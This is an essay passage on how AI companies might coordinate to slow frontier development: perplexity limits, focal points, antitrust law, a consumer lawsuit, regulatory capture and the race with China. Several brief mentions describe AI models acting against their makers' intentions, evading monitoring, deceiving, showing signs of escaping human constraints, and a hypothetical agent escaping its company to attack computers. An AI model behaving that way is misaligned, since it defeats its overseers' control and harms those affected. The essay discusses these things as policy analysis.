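Kaplan's second objection was that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could surely be very capable but would presumably predict ordinary text badly. His third objection was that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic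 has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and developers usually measure perplexity per token. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5, and the second seems much closer to the limit. The companies could avoid this by dividing total loss by the number of letters instead. They would still need a shared test text, and OpenAI's private code cannot serve as one. They would also have to keep that text out of everyone's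 training data.

The two companies' positions are closer than these objections suggest. Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already allowed for "other measurements" and had himself named the neglect of later training as a weakness. Larsen and colleagues, writing from outside the companies, take a similar view. They think a simple promise not to lower perplexity for a few months would do some good, though less than other ways of pacing. They also think it would be harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, because it at least involves a definite number.

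The exchange may matter more than either side's arguments. Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for bearing "a real cost". Kaplan then published Anthropic's loss curve, "responding in kind". Each company in turn gave up a little secrecy, and two wary players might begin to learn this way whether they can trust each other with more.

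### Why companies need the same measure

Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can coordinate on one of many choices. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station's only special merit as a meeting place was that each person expected the other to think of it. People now call such a choice a focal point.

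AI companies can talk to each other, but they face a similar problem because many different limits would work about equally well. A log-perplexity of 0.70 is hardly safer than one of 0.69, and a company will stop at whichever value it expects the others to respect. The companies may also prefer different measures. Suppose that OpenAI gets 3 and Anthropic gets 2 if both adopt perplexity, OpenAI gets 2 and Anthropic gets 3 if both adopt a broader set of measures, and each gets 0 if they adopt different ones. Both agreements are equilibria, and each company would rather accept the other's choice than have no agreement. The measure that everyone is already discussing then has an advantage, even if it is not the best one, and by December that measure was perplexity.

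An agreement also needs a shared measure so that companies recognise the same breaches. For example, one company might promise to keep its models within a limit on loss, while its rival judges them by overall capability. If the first company then uses reinforcement learning to turn a model like GPT-4o into one like o3, it has kept its promise by its own measure. But the rival sees the capability score jump from 127 to 149 and resumes racing, so the agreement collapses although neither company meant to break it.

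Schelling also noticed that countries at war find it easier to respect a ban on poison gas than a rule that permits some, because they can argue about how much is allowed. A limit on perplexity would be easy to state, but its exact value would be as arbitrary as any permitted amount of gas. Kaplan's four measures would be harder to game, but companies could disagree about whether a model that exceeds only one has broken the agreement. They might do better with one simple limit and embedded evaluators who decide whether a company has evaded it. The evaluators would have to report a breach to rival companies, not only to the company's own board, without revealing how the company trained its model.

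## Antitrust law, absent developers and China

If AI companies agreed on a limit and told each other about breaches, they might all do better than in a race. But an equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for all the players, and most of the people AI companies affect are not players. Companies that fix prices also escape an outcome that is bad for all of them, and their customers pay more as a result.

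Suppose two sellers make the same product at a cost of 4 a unit. 100 people buy it at a price of 7, and only 80 do at a price of 9. Buyers choose the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are the same. The table gives one seller's profit.

| | The other charges 9 | The other charges 7 |
|---|---|---|
| This seller charges 9 | 200 | 0 |
| This seller charges 7 | 300 | 150 |

In a single round this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sellers charge 7. If the chance of another round is at least two in three, the threat of a lasting price war can keep both at 9. Their joint profit then rises from 300 to 400. But the 80 remaining buyers pay 160 more in total and 20 people go without, so customers lose more than the sellers gain. One purpose of competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is to keep such sellers in the low-price equilibrium, which is worse for them.

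An agreement to slow AI development could harm customers in a similar way. They would wait longer for better models, and companies under less pressure could spend less on improving them. Unlike a price cartel, the agreement might also protect the public from a catastrophe. Suppose a slowdown would do 20 units of harm to customers and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm to the public. The slowdown is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, and the companies' support for a slowdown doesn't show that it is worthwhile, because they could profit from one that made nobody safer.

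### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause could count as an agreement to limit output, because rival companies would be promising each other to hold back new models.

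The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and the other developers stop working on similar ones. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

| Version of the scheme | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
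|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still halts another's work |
| The companies sign an agreement with each other | High, because a court might condemn it without hearing the case for safety |

A unilateral pause is the legally safest version but also the least useful, because a company that pauses alone has no assurance that its rivals will follow. Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for defecting would make a pause more likely to hold, but Felstead notes that they would also prove the existence and terms of an agreement. A price cartel needs the same mechanisms because its members are just as tempted to cheat.

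Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more lenient towards AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not their customers. But a company that wins may first spend years in court, facing claims for treble damages (three times the plaintiffs' proven losses).

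The threat of litigation makes cooperation less attractive to the companies. In the running matrix, two cooperators get 4 each and a lone defector gets 3. Suppose that two companies that slow down together each expect to lose 0.5 on average through lawsuits. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3.5 to each, and the confidence each needs that the other will slow down rises from 67 to 80 percent. If the expected loss is above 1, racing is the better choice even against a rival that slows down, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. This is the reverse of what can happen when an inspector fines defectors.

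### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of four AI developers endorsed a slower pace, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that people who pay for AI subscriptions would get less for their money. The plaintiffs want treble damages, a court order against the slowdown, and a jury trial on behalf of a class of customers.

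The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay is the offer and a rival's public reply is the acceptance. The plaintiffs are therefore using as evidence the same statements that created common knowledge among the companies.

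Amodei had also written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs, who do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, argue that Amodei's request proves the companies knew they were coordinating and that going ahead without a waiver proves intent.

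The weakness of the plaintiffs' case is that the companies had agreed on so little. Musk's statement that "Dario is right" does not commit SpaceXAI to any particular speed, and a company that slows down on its own judgment has not joined a conspiracy. An agreement with a date, a limit and a list of signers would do more to slow the race, but it would also give future plaintiffs a much stronger case. In early December 2026, the suit was less than three months old, and there was no news of a ruling.

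### What legal protection would change

Companies could get antitrust protection from Congress or from the agencies that enforce the law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The weakest form of protection is a letter about one plan.

| Protection | What it would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC | Tell companies how the agency views a plan they have described | States and private plaintiffs could still sue |
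| New guidelines on collaboration between competitors | Explain when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a pause | Courts could disagree |
| A waiver from Congress | Remove antitrust liability for the conduct it covers | Companies could still choose to race |
| A law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds | Bind every developer under it, so that they need no agreement with each other | Congress would have to set the thresholds |

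An antitrust waiver may be enough if the companies are in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would have to come with penalties for racing. Felstead considers a binding law the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but also the least likely in the near term.

The agencies currently have no general guidelines for collaboration between competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the 2000 guidelines at the end of its term because it no longer considered them reliable. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agencies asked for views on possible new guidance on 23 February 2026. Several respondents asked for protection for joint safety work by AI companies.

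Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. The Chamber, which represents American businesses, published their answers on 17 November without naming them. Two suggested business review letters, and one of them asked the agencies to answer promptly but also warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another respondent wanted regulation in advance instead, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives would not keep people safe.

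The sharpest answer questioned whether antitrust officials should weigh safety against competition at all. The respondent thought that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids it and that the agencies lack the expertise. The respondent also thought that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, companies would soon ask for other social goals to count. This respondent still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can withdraw guidance that is no longer useful more easily than Congress can amend a law.

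Existing law may also leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, as the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models, for example, does not reduce anyone's output. Pacing raises harder legal questions than most safety work because a promise to delay the next model does reduce output.

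### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they work to its advantage. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, raised this possibility three days after Amodei's essay. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

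Ferguson's worry makes economic sense because an exemption and costly regulation could together protect a cartel that neither would protect alone. The exemption could let the leading companies stop competing with each other, but newcomers could then win their customers unless the cost of regulation kept them out. The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the exemption they sought as broad. Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

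Others object to the exemption but not to the talks. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

Karpf thinks that Amodei is sincere and that his three steps could be good ideas, but objects that they all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. For instance, the government would require Anthropic's rivals to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would rather regulators used their existing powers, and cites former FTC chair Lina Khan, who has said that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

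Karpf also asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. If their salaries matched those of Anthropic's engineers, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for a job there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. This objection matters for coordination as well as for public safety, because a clean report from an evaluator loyal to the company gives rivals little reason to slow down. Companies could partly address it by paying evaluators from a common fund and letting rivals choose each company's evaluators.

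Amodei had answered an earlier version of the charge when Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also said that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The exemption is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small companies. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's intentions toward large rivals, which might have to spend more than Anthropic to follow the same rules.

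Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, as a test of their sincerity. But a company that slowed down alone could lose its position even if its fears were genuine, and companies that slowed down together would invite lawsuits like the one that followed within a week. A refusal would therefore prove little about their motives, though their response to the terms of an agreement might reveal more. Companies that want safety rather than a cartel should be willing to keep competing on price and to let an outsider decide when the slowdown ends.

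### How a lead limits a partial agreement

Even a lawful agreement among American companies would leave out developers elsewhere. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company behind the frontier adds no danger, so a partial agreement is as safe as a complete one until an outsider catches up.

For this reason, Amodei wrote that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. In the passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei warned that if they slowed down by more than this lead, Chinese projects would overtake them and threaten national security.

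Suppose the American lead is eight months, meaning that Chinese developers at their present speed will need eight months to match today's American models. If the Americans slow to half their former speed while the Chinese keep their pace, the lead shrinks by half a month every month, so it lasts 16 months.

| Speed of American companies | Time until China draws level | American progress in that time, in months at the old speed | Time gained |
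|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 8 months | 0 | 8 months |
| Half | 16 months | 8 | 8 months |
| Three-quarters | 32 months | 24 | 8 months |

If the Americans lead by L months and slow to a fraction g of their old speed, their lead lasts L / (1 − g) months. A milder slowdown can last longer, but the total time gained is always L. If they have an eight-month lead and want to stay three months ahead, they gain only five months.

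Amodei hopes for more than this. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Under these assumptions, an agreement among democracies could provide that time only if they led by at least a year, and the delay would use up their entire lead.

Many safety measures would barely reduce America's lead over China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete demands from safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If such measures slowed American companies by 2 percent, an eight-month lead would take 400 months, or about 33 years, to disappear. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against a long pause than against testing and audits.

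The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers go at the same speed whatever the Americans do. If they make half of their progress by imitating American models, they slow to three-quarters speed when the Americans slow to half. The lead then lasts 32 months instead of 16, and the Americans gain 16 months. If Chinese developers only imitated, they would never overtake, and the lead would not limit how long the Americans could go slowly. But if they can buy more computing power while the Americans go slowly, they catch up sooner.

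Anthropic has argued for keeping computing power from Chinese developers. In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, it says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Export controls that preserve the lead would give American companies more time to slow down. But Chinese officials could see them, like the chip limits of October 2022, as a sign of racing, which would make it harder to include China in the agreement later.

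It is unclear what an eight-month lead means or how bad losing it would be. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead concerns and how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. The less harm falling slightly behind would do, the more the members of a partial agreement can safely slow down. The lead is also hard for outsiders to measure, so a company that wanted to end a slowdown could say that China was catching up. The AI Now Institute points out that since the mid-2010s industry has used talk of an arms race with China to oppose regulation, including a package of antitrust reforms.

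Members may also want to leave the agreement before the whole lead is gone. If one member is eight months ahead of Chinese developers and another only three, and both slow to half speed, the Chinese developers catch up with the second company after six months. That company may then start to lose customers and want to race again, although the leader still has ten months before they catch up with it. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, knowing when the agreement will end also gives them a reason to defect beforehand, as in a repeated game with a known last round. In a stag hunt, they have no such reason, provided that each expects the others to stay until the end.

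### China's position

These limits apply only while China stays outside the agreement. Most people who advocate a complete pause want a mutual one, and the campaign group Pause AI asks for an enforceable treaty that China would also sign. In September 2026 such a treaty looked unlikely. When American executives called for a slower pace, Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was doing anything similar.

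In November, however, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, this was the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

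In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries race if either thinks the danger is small. The essay in the Party's journal makes it more likely that some Chinese leaders think the danger is large, and it is harder to dismiss than a diplomat's speech because Party officials are among the journal's main readers. But it does not commit any Chinese developer to a slower pace. American executives had said similar things for years while their companies raced, so Chinese officials could reasonably ask them for better evidence too.

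If an AI agent escapes from an American company and attacks Chinese computers, officials can use a hotline for AI incidents to explain that nobody ordered the attack. This makes retaliation for an accident less likely, and repeated honest use could build some trust. But a hotline cannot show either government how fast the other's developers are going, so an agreement on pace that included China would need both a hotline and verification.

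Open-weight models are a more immediate problem for a partial agreement. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the model. In late 2026 the best of these models were Chinese and some months behind the frontier. If that gap lasts, a dangerous capability that first appears in a closed American model will be available to anyone some months later, possibly without safeguards. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. American companies can still use those months to repair vulnerable software or prepare other defences.

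The same models limit the harm a cartel could do. If American companies let their products stagnate, customers could switch within months to a model they can run themselves. As the gap between those models and the companies' products narrows, subscribers have less to fear from an agreement to slow down, but such an agreement can also gain less time for safety work.
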